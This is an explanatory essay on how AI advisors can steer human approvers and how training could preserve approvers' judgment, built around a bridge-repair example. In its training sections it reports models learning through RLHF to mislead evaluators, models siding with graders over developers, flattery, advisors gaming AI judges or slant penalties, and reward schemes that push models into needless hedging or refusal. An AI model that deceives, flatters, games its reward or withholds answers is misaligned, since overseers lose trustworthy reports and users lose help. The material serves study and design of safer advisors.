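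The deadline stays because she may need to plan around it, but she now knows that missing it would have no consequences. The compliment is gone because it is irrelevant to the bearing. The other cities' choices are gone too, because they depended on budgets and traffic that she knows nothing about. If the advisor had those details, it could report them for all 40 cities.

The plain version contains more facts than the original, and volume persuades, but several of the facts now count against the option the advisor prefers. It also takes a minute longer to read, which is worthwhile for a €900,000 decision. For a €900 one, the advisor might give only the options, its preference and the main doubt.

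### If no wording is neutral

A critic could object that the plain version also steers. Some option has to come first, and sorting by price draws attention to money. Listing failures before non-failures may make the failures more prominent. The calm tone could suggest that nothing is urgent. If every wording has some influence, it seems arbitrary to call one version information and another steering.

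No wording is perfectly neutral, but an advisor can disclose which option it favors and choose wording it would keep if it favored the opposite one.

Suppose the advisor had assumed that a sudden failure would cost €5 million and therefore leaned toward monitoring. In the plain version, it would have to change only the paragraph about its lean. The persuasive note would need rewriting from start to finish:

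> An engineer of your experience will see at once that this bearing can stay. Photographs show only 6 mm of wear. Of 100 bridges like this one, **96** would go five years without a sudden failure. Twenty-nine cities in the region are monitoring theirs. You would save €860,000.

Both persuasive notes are true, but they support opposite decisions. Their wording depends on what the advisor wants the engineer to do, while most of the plain version depends only on the facts about the bridge. Sorting the options by price doesn't depend on the advisor's preference either, because an advisor who favoured either decision could do it. The order may still influence the engineer, but the advisor didn't choose it to favour an option.

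The test also applies to which checks the advisor orders. If an advisor that leaned toward monitoring would have ordered the hand measurement, an advisor that leans toward replacement should order it too, or explain why it didn't. Bias in the choice of checks is harder to detect than bias in wording, because the engineer can't see the checks that nobody ran. A second system without the advisor's lean could propose its own list of checks for the engineer to compare with the advisor's.

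An advisor can pass the test without false balance. If the photographs, the sensor and a hand measurement all showed 16 mm, an honest advisor leaning either way would report that they agree.

Disclosing the advisor's lean doesn't remove its influence, as the Greenfields trial showed. But an engineer who knows that the advisor leans toward replacement because it assumed a loss of €80 million can at least substitute her own figure. Testers can check whether approvers do this by reversing the lean and seeing whether the approvers' decisions change with it.

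## Should the approver decide first, and how often should approval be asked?

An engineer who reads that a failure would cost the city €80 million can still substitute her own figure, but the advisor's may already have influenced it. One remedy is to make her commit to an answer before she opens the report. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to make people think before they can accept advice. Other forms make people wait for the advice or ask for it. The experiment that started research on cognitive forcing with AI advice had encouraging results, but later results have been mixed.

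### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

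| Ingredient people chose to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's choice, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| The right one, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps helped people resist wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

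Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the steps also led people to reject good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without a forcing step and 67% with one. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the same shifts applied, a forcing step would lower accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, because the 5-point loss when the AI was right would outweigh the 19-point gain when it was wrong (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 19).

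The evidence for the common claim that people dislike these steps is modest. Participants rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they were almost as willing to use it often (3.62 against 3.78, a difference that could be chance). The stronger evidence is that people who did better on the questions the AI got wrong tended to trust and like the system less. This is a correlation, and they may have disliked the effort or simply noticed that the AI made mistakes.

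Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the steps mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thought. In that half of the sample, people followed the AI's wrong choice 57% of the time with a forcing step and 77% without one. In the other half, the figures were 37% and 50%, which was not a significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, both halves found the right ingredient far more often with a forcing step (up from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The benefit was clearly limited to the first half on just one measure, a stricter one that also required the best replacement ingredient. The researchers analysed each half separately, so their results don't establish that the steps helped one half more than the other.

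### When judging first did not help

Deciding first should help approvers most when the AI malfunctions, because they have their own answer to compare with its output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, where 48 participants each classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper describes the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

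The researchers told all the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the later blocks. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the physicians classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds, while the other half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording.

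Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Physicians who judged first did no better overall, although the researchers had predicted they would. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about nine times in a hundred, so it is not firm evidence that judging first does harm.

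The physicians' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first block, so judging first preserved their own assessment. But they changed some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every wrong final answer in that block matched the AI's.

The physicians' confidence in their first answers also fell, though their accuracy had not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. That would have been a reasonable response to what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right about three recordings in four and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in about eight of every nine disagreements. Recording her own answer first does not correct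 a false belief about the AI's reliability.

Forcing may also have worked better with the meals because of the type of error. The simulated AI missed an ingredient that people could see by looking at the photograph again, but a physician who listens again to a faint murmur may be no more certain than before.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. A hospital that recorded the physicians' first answers could have noticed the decline more easily, because they would have disagreed with the AI more often. For example, a physician who is right on three recordings in four would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 30% of recordings, and would disagree on 75% if the AI were always wrong. First answers can therefore be useful to collect even if they don't improve individual decisions. Schlicker and colleagues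 likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

### Questions and hints instead of answers

A forcing step can also come after the advice, as a question that prompts the approver to reflect on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans, and drafts based on those plans, for five writing tasks. The tasks included analysing app reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

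After a first look at the plan and draft, one group just clicked "Proceed". A second group identified an assumption behind at least one step. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth did both exercises.

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is weak support for adding either the assumptions question or the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it missed fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008), but not significantly fewer than those who just clicked "Proceed". In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question (odds ratio 0.45). Participants felt that doing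 both exercises was more helpful, but it brought no clear improvement.

Interviews with 12 other people show how such a question can help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to the plan and found a step that relied on information missing from the source material. For the bridge, the equivalent question would be "What does this recommendation assume about the cost of a failure?", which would direct the engineer to the €80 million.

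The wording of the question also matters because it directs the approver's attention. In the experiment, people could choose from a list of assumptions written by GPT-4o or enter their own. If a model leaves the most doubtful assumption off such a list, someone who ticks another may feel that she has checked the plan.

An advisor could instead supply a relevant fact and leave the conclusion to the approver. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a task where people chose the better of two exercise programmes for a fictitious person. Some participants saw a hint such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", but not the AI's recommendation.

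Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only hints learned more about the task than those who also saw recommendations, but they also went along with the AI's errors more often (p = 0.04 for both). The hints were true even when the AI's choice of programme was wrong. For example, someone whose goal was flexibility might be told, correctly, that running is a hard workout. People may have thought about the hint and found it convincing. Making people work out the answer themselves can teach them something, but it doesn't keep a badly chosen fact from misleading them.

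### Adapting the help to the person and the case

The same research tested whether a system could learn when to give each kind of help. The researchers collected decisions from 142 people, who received varying kinds of help: none, a hint, a recommendation with a hint, or a button that revealed the recommendation. An algorithm then estimated which kind of help worked best in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the type of question, the person's need for cognition, how well the person had done so far, and whether the AI was right.

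The algorithm learned by reinforcement, which means that it favoured the choices that had earned the most reward in the recorded data. The reward was

reward = (1 − λ) × (correct answer now) + λ × (correct answer later, without help)

With λ = 0, the system tried to make the current decision accurate. With λ = 1, it tried to teach the person.

The researchers tested the resulting systems on 316 new people and then another 964. In both experiments, people were more accurate with the accuracy-focused system than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

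These gains depended on information that a real advisor wouldn't have. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking into account how confident the AI is, but in the experiments the system had data on whether the AI was right, and it often withheld help when the AI was wrong. With only two programmes to choose from, it could have used that data to name the correct one every time. The result shows that withholding wrong advice would help, but not that a real advisor could identify which advice is wrong.

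The experiments also provide little evidence for tailoring help to personality. The accuracy-focused system gave similar help to people with a high and a low need for cognition (p = 0.10 for the difference). The teaching-focused system gave the two groups different help. People with a low need for cognition learned more from it than from the accuracy-focused system in the first experiment, but not in the larger one.

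When people had to click a button to see the advice, those with a low need for cognition clicked it only 21% of the time, while those with a high need clicked it 52% of the time. For many people, then, advice on request amounts to no advice, which protects them from the advisor's errors but also deprives them of its correct answers. Buçinca and colleagues found these click rates in their data after the algorithm had treated "button" and "no help" as near substitutes for people with a low need for cognition.

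### Keeping the two judgments separate

An organisation can go further and never show the advice to the person judging. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI answer the same question separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The method's accuracy is then

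h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the method is right about 93% of the time, more often than either person or the AI alone.

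Real errors overlap more than that, so the researchers recalculated the results of existing experiments, using 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. Separate judgment was more accurate than AI advice in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points.

The advantage came from how the two approaches handled disagreements.

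| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person's final answer was right | Second person's answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who answered first and then saw the AI's advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI about twice as often. When each kind of disagreement is weighted by how common it was, the advised people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements and the second person in about 62%.

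Always siding with the AI would also have been right in about 62% of those disagreements (21 out of 34), so on these rounded averages separate judgment was about as accurate as the AI alone. It also adds independence, because at least one person reaches every final answer without seeing the AI's. An organisation that has to keep people in charge can therefore do so with little or no loss of accuracy, at least on questions like these.

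Separate judgment takes more labour, because a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison also somewhat favours separate judgment, because it compares one advised person with a method that can use two people. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled staff as second judges, since they would see only the disputed cases. Unlike the people in the original experiments, these judges would know that a case was disputed, and nobody has tested how that would affect them.

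The method fails if people can't do the task. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51% of the time, and three of the seven versions of AI help with explanations or accuracy information beat separate judgment. The method also protects poorly against a broken AI. If the AI is always wrong, as in the last block of the heart-sound study, the final answer is right only when both people are right, which happens in about 56% of cases for two physicians who are each right 75% of the time.

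Many approvals don't fit the method. It needs a short list of possible answers and people who can choose one without the AI, but organisations often use an advisor because nobody has time to read all the sensor records. If the engineer works from a file that the advisor assembled, both judgments depend on the advisor's selection of evidence. The method also can't settle a judgment call. If the engineer and the advisor disagree because she puts the cost of a failure at €30 million and the advisor assumes €80 million, a second engineer would only add a third opinion about a figure that the council should set.

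Before opening the recommendation, the engineer could still write down what a sudden failure would cost the city and what she thinks the photographs show, and leave the five-year forecast to the advisor. None of these experiments tested a partial first answer like this, but it takes only minutes and doesn't make her repeat work that the advisor does better. It could also reduce the blame she faces if something goes wrong, since mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's warning.

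### What a 93% approval rate means

Even a short forcing step becomes a burden if the approver has to repeat it all day. Coding agents, for example, may ask permission before each command or file change. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts.

Such figures raise the concern of approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive because they face many requests and nearly all of them are harmless. This can be sensible when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 500 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to check, a user spends more than four hours checking for every harmful request she could catch. If most harmful requests would do little damage, her time is better spent on other things.

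But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A careful user who refuses exactly those 70 has the same 93% approval rate as a careless user who refuses 70 at random and catches about five of the bad ones. To tell them apart, an organisation has to know which requests each user refused.

It makes more sense to send engineers fewer approval requests, so that they can give each one more attention. A target for refusals wouldn't help, because it could push them to reject good recommendations.

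### Which decisions to send for approval

Suppose the engineer receives 40 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes for each. Two contain a serious error, and she catches 30% of such errors in 12 minutes and 80% in an hour. If she reviews everything, she catches an average of 0.6 errors a day. If the city sends her only eight, she has an hour for each, and how many errors she catches depends on which eight it picks.

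| Which eight she reviews | Errors among them | Errors she catches per day |
|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Chosen at random | 0.4 | 0.32 |

She does better with fewer requests only if the eight contain more than 0.75 errors on average (0.6 / 0.8). That is about 38% of the two errors in 20% of the recommendations. Cutting requests without a good way to choose which ones to keep would make her less effective, even though she would feel less rushed.

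The numbers are invented, and a real city should also consider how much damage each error would do. The city could sort its decisions roughly as follows.

| Kind of decision | Example | What the city could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo | Ordering a hand measurement | Let the advisor act within a spending limit, and review a random sample |
| Frequent, factual and checkable | Sorting bearings by measured wear | Accept the output, and review uncertain cases and a random sample |
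| Expensive or hard to undo | Replacing a bearing | Ask for approval, with enough time to investigate |
| Dependent on values that nobody has settled | Choosing the cost of a sudden failure | Ask before the advisor starts its analysis |

The city, not the advisor, should write the rules for what needs approval. Otherwise an advisor that favours replacement could keep a decision away from the engineer by classing it as routine. The rules should apply to the total effect of related actions, since ten €5,000 purchases for one repair could each fall under a limit that their €50,000 total would exceed.

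When an advisor asks for approval matters as much as how often it asks. In the Greenfields trial, four choices about method largely determined the final recommendation, so an approver who saw only that recommendation would have been too late to influence them. The bridge advisor should ask the engineer how serious a failure would be before it compares the repairs. Asking that one question early could spare the engineer several later ones.

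Forcing steps should be limited to the same few decisions. Buçinca and colleagues proposed in 2021 that systems use them only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the result substantially. An engineer who has to write down her own view before approving a €900,000 replacement may take the step seriously, but if she has to do it 40 times a day, she will probably start typing whatever lets her open the report.

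## How could a model be trained to advise in this way?

The city can instruct its advisor to include the partial repair, give the €60 million break-even figure and leave the form blank. But the city can't foresee every report, and when its instructions don't cover a case, the advisor relies on habits from training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing the habits they want their models to have.

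### What developers already ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models should similarly never try to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

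| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May the model give its own view? | Generally not on moral questions, though it should answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists | Yes, but it should be wary of promoting its views |
| How should it treat opposing positions? | Give the strongest arguments for each, with space in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Offer balanced perspectives where relevant |
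| How should it express doubt? | In everyday language, with percentages only on request | With no more or less confidence than it has |
| Must it volunteer facts? | Deliberately withholding a fact that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying | It has a weak duty to volunteer facts and a stronger duty not to deceive |
| Can a business that deploys the model change this? | Explicit instructions can override the honesty and objectivity rules, within OpenAI's usage policies | A business can restrict topics or promote its products, but can't order deception that could harm users |

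OpenAI's preference for everyday language is awkward for an approver, because people interpret phrases like "pretty sure" differently. But it is only a default, so the city can ask for percentages instead. The rule on overriding matters more if the city buys its advisor from a company that also sells bearings.

Both documents allow the model to make a recommendation. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, OpenAI wants the model to help the user think and not to answer for them. An engineer who asks for a recommendation on a bearing needs the recommendation as well as help thinking. Askell and colleagues warn against "epistemic cowardice", or giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

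The rules on steering and deception mostly concern what the model is trying to do, so they may not cover an advisor that slants its reports unintentionally. They also give little guidance on judgment calls inside an analysis. OpenAI asks models to state assumptions and to ask questions when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, which would cover the cost of a bridge failure if the model recognised it as an assumption. In the Greenfields trial, an agent with no assigned position picked the same five options in 91% of runs, and it could have done so without noticing there was anything to ask. Askell and colleagues do worry, though, that a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike.

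This version of the Model Spec dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on steering. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may fall short of theirs. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI-written prompts and AI judges to test 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how models should behave. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers.

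### Why approval is the wrong reward

Developers have often trained models on people's preferences. Evaluators compare two answers, a preference model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward for the model being trained. That model then gets a higher reward for writing whatever evaluators tend to like.

Suppose evaluators approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the model is right 70% of the time. They approve 78% of its answers (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the model becomes right 80% of the time, approval rises to 82%. If its accuracy stays the same but its wrong answers become convincing enough to win approval 65% of the time, approval rises to 82.5%. Training that rewards approval would therefore reinforce both changes about equally, and making wrong answers convincing may well be easier than making more answers right.

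Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described. Their evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but better at convincing people. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The models were small by today's standards, but an engineer with 12 minutes for each report is in much the same position as those evaluators.

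Users' own ratings have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to screen 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

| What the conversation could distort | What happens | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The user comes to believe something false | The engineer thinks the wear is 16 mm when it is 6 mm |
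| Value judgments | The user hands a moral or value judgment to the AI | She adopts the advisor's €80 million without asking whether she agrees |
| Actions | The user hands over a decision or action that depends on values | She signs an order that she would not have chosen |

Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In these conversations, some users asked for complete messages to a partner and apparently sent them word for word. A few later wrote that they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

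Yet users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the response with more potential for distortion.

These findings concern a conversation's potential effect on a user, which is easier to observe in a transcript than its actual effect. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't. And some users may sincerely want to defer, which Sharma and colleagues don't count as a harm in itself. Still, a developer who trains on these ratings would reward the model for such conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model conspicuously flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and concluded that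 this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Rewarding the advisor when the engineer signs off would be even worse. The advisor would get the most reward if the engineer never refused anything, and on a judgment call no later error would reveal the problem.

Replacing the human evaluator with a better grader doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of the model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Any reward for good advice could therefore produce a model that aims at the reward and gives good advice only when that earns the reward.

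### Candidate methods

Developers have several alternatives to approval, and they can combine them. None has yet been shown to preserve an approver's judgment on decisions like the bridge repair.

| Method | What earns the reward | Data it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles with AI feedback | An AI judge's view that the advice follows the principles | Principles and many sample cases | Tested on harmful requests and used in commercial models |
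| Examples revised by experts | Similarity to the experts' versions | Expert time | Tested for following instructions in general |
| Calibrated statements | Probabilities that match outcomes | Questions with known answers | Tested on factual questions |
| The reader's decision | A better decision or forecast after reading | Cases that a grader can score, and readers | Tested on factual questions |
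| Penalty for slant | The same presentation whichever option the advisor favours | Sample cases, without right answers | A proposal, with tests of a related method |

### Written principles with AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Constitutional AI*. Applied to the bridge advisor, it would work as follows:

1. The model drafts a recommendation.
2. A model criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it.
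3. The developer trains the advisor to produce text like the rewritten version.
4. The advisor writes pairs of new recommendations, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better follows the principle.
5. Those choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for further training.

Bai and colleagues used this method to train a model that people judged less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. It was also less evasive. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses.

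A developer could add a principle for advisors, such as "Prefer the report that would need the fewest changes if the advisor favoured the opposite option." An AI judge can apply this without knowing how much a bridge failure would cost, so the method suits judgment calls. The principle also gives the judge more specific guidance than "respect the user's autonomy". The preference model in *Who's in Charge?* suggests that training for general virtues isn't enough.

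The advisor can game the method by learning what looks principled to the judge. AI judges are less likely to reject a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible explanation, so they may also pass a report that sounds balanced but leaves out the photographs. To catch the omission, the judge would need the full inspection file as well as the report.

### Recommendations revised by experts

Experts can also show the model what to write by revising its drafts. An experienced engineer restores the missing option, replaces "eight times as likely" with counts, and moves the €80 million assumption to where a reader will see it. The developer then trains the model to be more likely to produce the expert's wording. Alternatively, the developer can use the draft and the revision as a pair to train a preference model, with the revision marked as the better version.

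Human-written examples are a standard part of training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then added a preference model. Evaluators preferred answers from the resulting small model to those from a model more than 100 times its size. The experiment covered instructions in general, and using expert revisions to protect approvers' judgment is still a proposal.

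However, a model can learn to copy the form of the experts' revisions without doing the analysis behind them. If every revision contains a break-even figure, the model may learn to include one even when it hasn't done the calculation. It can also learn the experts' values. If the experts all come from cities with large budgets, they may treat €80 million as the obvious cost of a failure in their revisions.

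A developer could reduce the second problem by asking experts who disagree about values to revise the same report. The model can learn about presentation from the parts where their versions agree. If one expert changes the recommendation itself and another leaves it alone, the case probably involves a judgment call, and the training example should present it as one.

### Rewards for calibrated statements

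For questions with known answers, a developer can reward the model with the Brier score, which is best on average when the stated probability equals the true one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues combined it with a reward for right answers. The model had to give an answer and its confidence, and earned

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training on this reward improved calibration substantially without making the model less accurate, including on kinds of questions that it had not trained on.

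New five-year forecasts would take too long to score, but a developer could use old inspection files, as long as the model's training data doesn't include what happened to the bridges.

If the advisor chooses which claims to attach probabilities to, it can improve its score with easy ones, such as a 99% chance that the bridge will still be standing tomorrow. The grader should therefore choose the questions. Even then, the reward doesn't prevent slanted advice, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor steered the judge while reporting every result truthfully. Calibration also can't be measured for the value of L, the loss from a sudden failure, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

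### Rewards for what the reader decides

A more direct approach is to reward the model for how its advice affects the reader. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues had a model write a passage on a topic. A simulated reader, also a language model, used the passage to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was higher when the reader put more probability on the right answer. The model was penalized more for a passage that made the reader confident in a wrong answer than for one that conveyed the model's uncertainty.

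The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Both simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its passages than from those of comparison models trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler reader, a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. When people judged the trained model's answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers than before training and about as many right ones. This is the most encouraging result for the approach, because the people were not part of the training.

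Both experiments used questions with right answers. The best decision about the bridge also depends on what the approver knows and values, so the reward has to account for that.

### The reward applied to the bridge

Suppose a developer writes two versions of a simulated case, both with the prices and chances of failure in the original three-option table. In one version, a second crossing will open nearby this winter, and in the other, none is planned. The advisor's files are the same in both and don't mention a second crossing, but each simulated approver knows which version she is in. The half of the approvers who get the version with the second crossing put the loss from a sudden failure at €30 million, because traffic could use that crossing. The other half put the loss at €80 million. The advisor writes one report without knowing who will read it.

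Each simulated approver reads the report and picks an option. The grader then uses her own figure for the loss to calculate the expected cost of her choice, and subtracts the expected cost of the cheapest option under that figure. The reward is the negative of this extra cost. For an approver with the €30 million figure, partial repair has the lowest expected cost, €750,000, so choosing replacement at €1.05 million adds €300,000. For one with the €80 million figure, replacement has the lowest expected cost, €1.3 million, and choosing partial repair adds €200,000.

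We assume that approvers follow a bare recommendation, because it gives them nothing to connect their knowledge to. We also assume that they choose at random if all they learn from the report is that the decision depends on many factors.

| What the report contains | Extra cost if the loss is €30 million | Extra cost if the loss is €80 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace now" | €300,000 | €0 | €150,000 |
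| "Choose partial repair" | €0 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| "It depends on many factors" | €263,000 | €713,000 | €488,000 |
| Prices, chances of failure and the €60 million break-even figure | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The full report earns the highest reward because it lets each approver use a fact that the advisor didn't have. If every simulated approver had the €80 million figure, "replace now" would also have no extra cost, and explaining would earn the advisor no extra reward.

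If approvers are less careful, the advisor could even earn a higher reward by giving less information. Suppose they misapply the break-even figure one time in ten and pick the other repair. The full report then adds an average cost of €30,000 when the loss is €30 million (the version with the crossing) and €20,000 when it is €80 million. If only 5% of approvers get the version with the crossing, the average extra cost is €20,500 with the full report and €15,000 with "replace now". The full report does better only when more than about 7% get that version. A developer who wants advice that lets approvers use their own knowledge therefore has to include enough approvers in training whose knowledge changes the answer, even if such people are rarer in real offices.

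The grader must also use each approver's own figure for the loss. If it scored every decision using a loss of €80 million, the advisor would get the highest score by persuading approvers who put the loss at €30 million to change their figure.

All of this is a proposal, and the numbers are invented. The hardest part would be writing realistic simulated cases, with facts that an engineer would plausibly know and an advisor would plausibly miss.

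### A penalty for slant

A developer can also borrow the coin flip from the Greenfields trial. One copy of the advisor gets the inspection file and an instruction to favour replacement, and another gets the same file and an instruction to favour monitoring. Simulated approvers read one report or the other. The penalty is

penalty = k × flip rate

where k sets how much the developer cares about slant. If 85% choose replacement after the first report and 25% after the second, the flip rate is 60 points. The method needs no right answers, so it can cover judgment calls that calibration rewards can't reach.

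Nobody appears to have trained an advisor this way. The closest tested method is in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), by Chua, Rees and colleagues. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason the same way whether or not a prompt hinted at an answer. Training against one kind of hint reduced biased reasoning from that kind by 86% on new tasks, and from other kinds by 37% on average. This shows that consistency training can work beyond the cases in the training set, although it made the model, rather than its readers, harder to influence.

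An advisor could avoid the penalty by writing nothing useful, because two empty reports have the same effect. It could also ignore the instruction and push replacement both times. This loophole is serious for a model that already tends to choose the same options in nearly every run, because its own lean would go unnoticed. The developer can partly close it by also changing the evidence. When the wear reading drops from 16 mm to 6 mm, approvers with the €80 million figure should move from replacement to partial repair, and an advisor whose reports don't produce that shift should lose reward.

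The penalty also applies to open argument. An advisor that discloses its lean and argues well for it will convince some approvers, and the formula penalizes that influence like any other slant. A developer who wants approvers to hear a good argument has to keep k small and accept some of the argument's influence, while one who wants the advisor only to inform can set k high.

### Endless hedging and refusal

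An advisor will learn to hedge if training penalizes a confident wrong answer more than it rewards a confident right one. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but training also requires a numerical reward for each outcome, and those numbers determine how often the model hedges or gives no answer.

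Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8 and no answer 0. The table shows what a model that maximises its average score would do under different penalties.

| Confident wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer | Stays silent if its chance of being right is below | Answers confidently if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 38% | 71% |
| −3 | −0.5 | 38% | 93% |
| −3 | −2 | 71% | 83% |

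All three rows follow OpenAI's order. In the middle row, the model hedges everything between 38% and 93%, so an approver can't tell a near-certainty from a guess. In the last row, it declines to answer many questions that it would have gotten right two-thirds of the time.

Training against hedging can make advice more pleasant but less safe to rely on, because it may remove useful caveats along with annoying ones. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and its release notes attribute the changes to user feedback. Users can easily recognise an annoying caveat, but they may not recognise one that would have saved them from a mistake.

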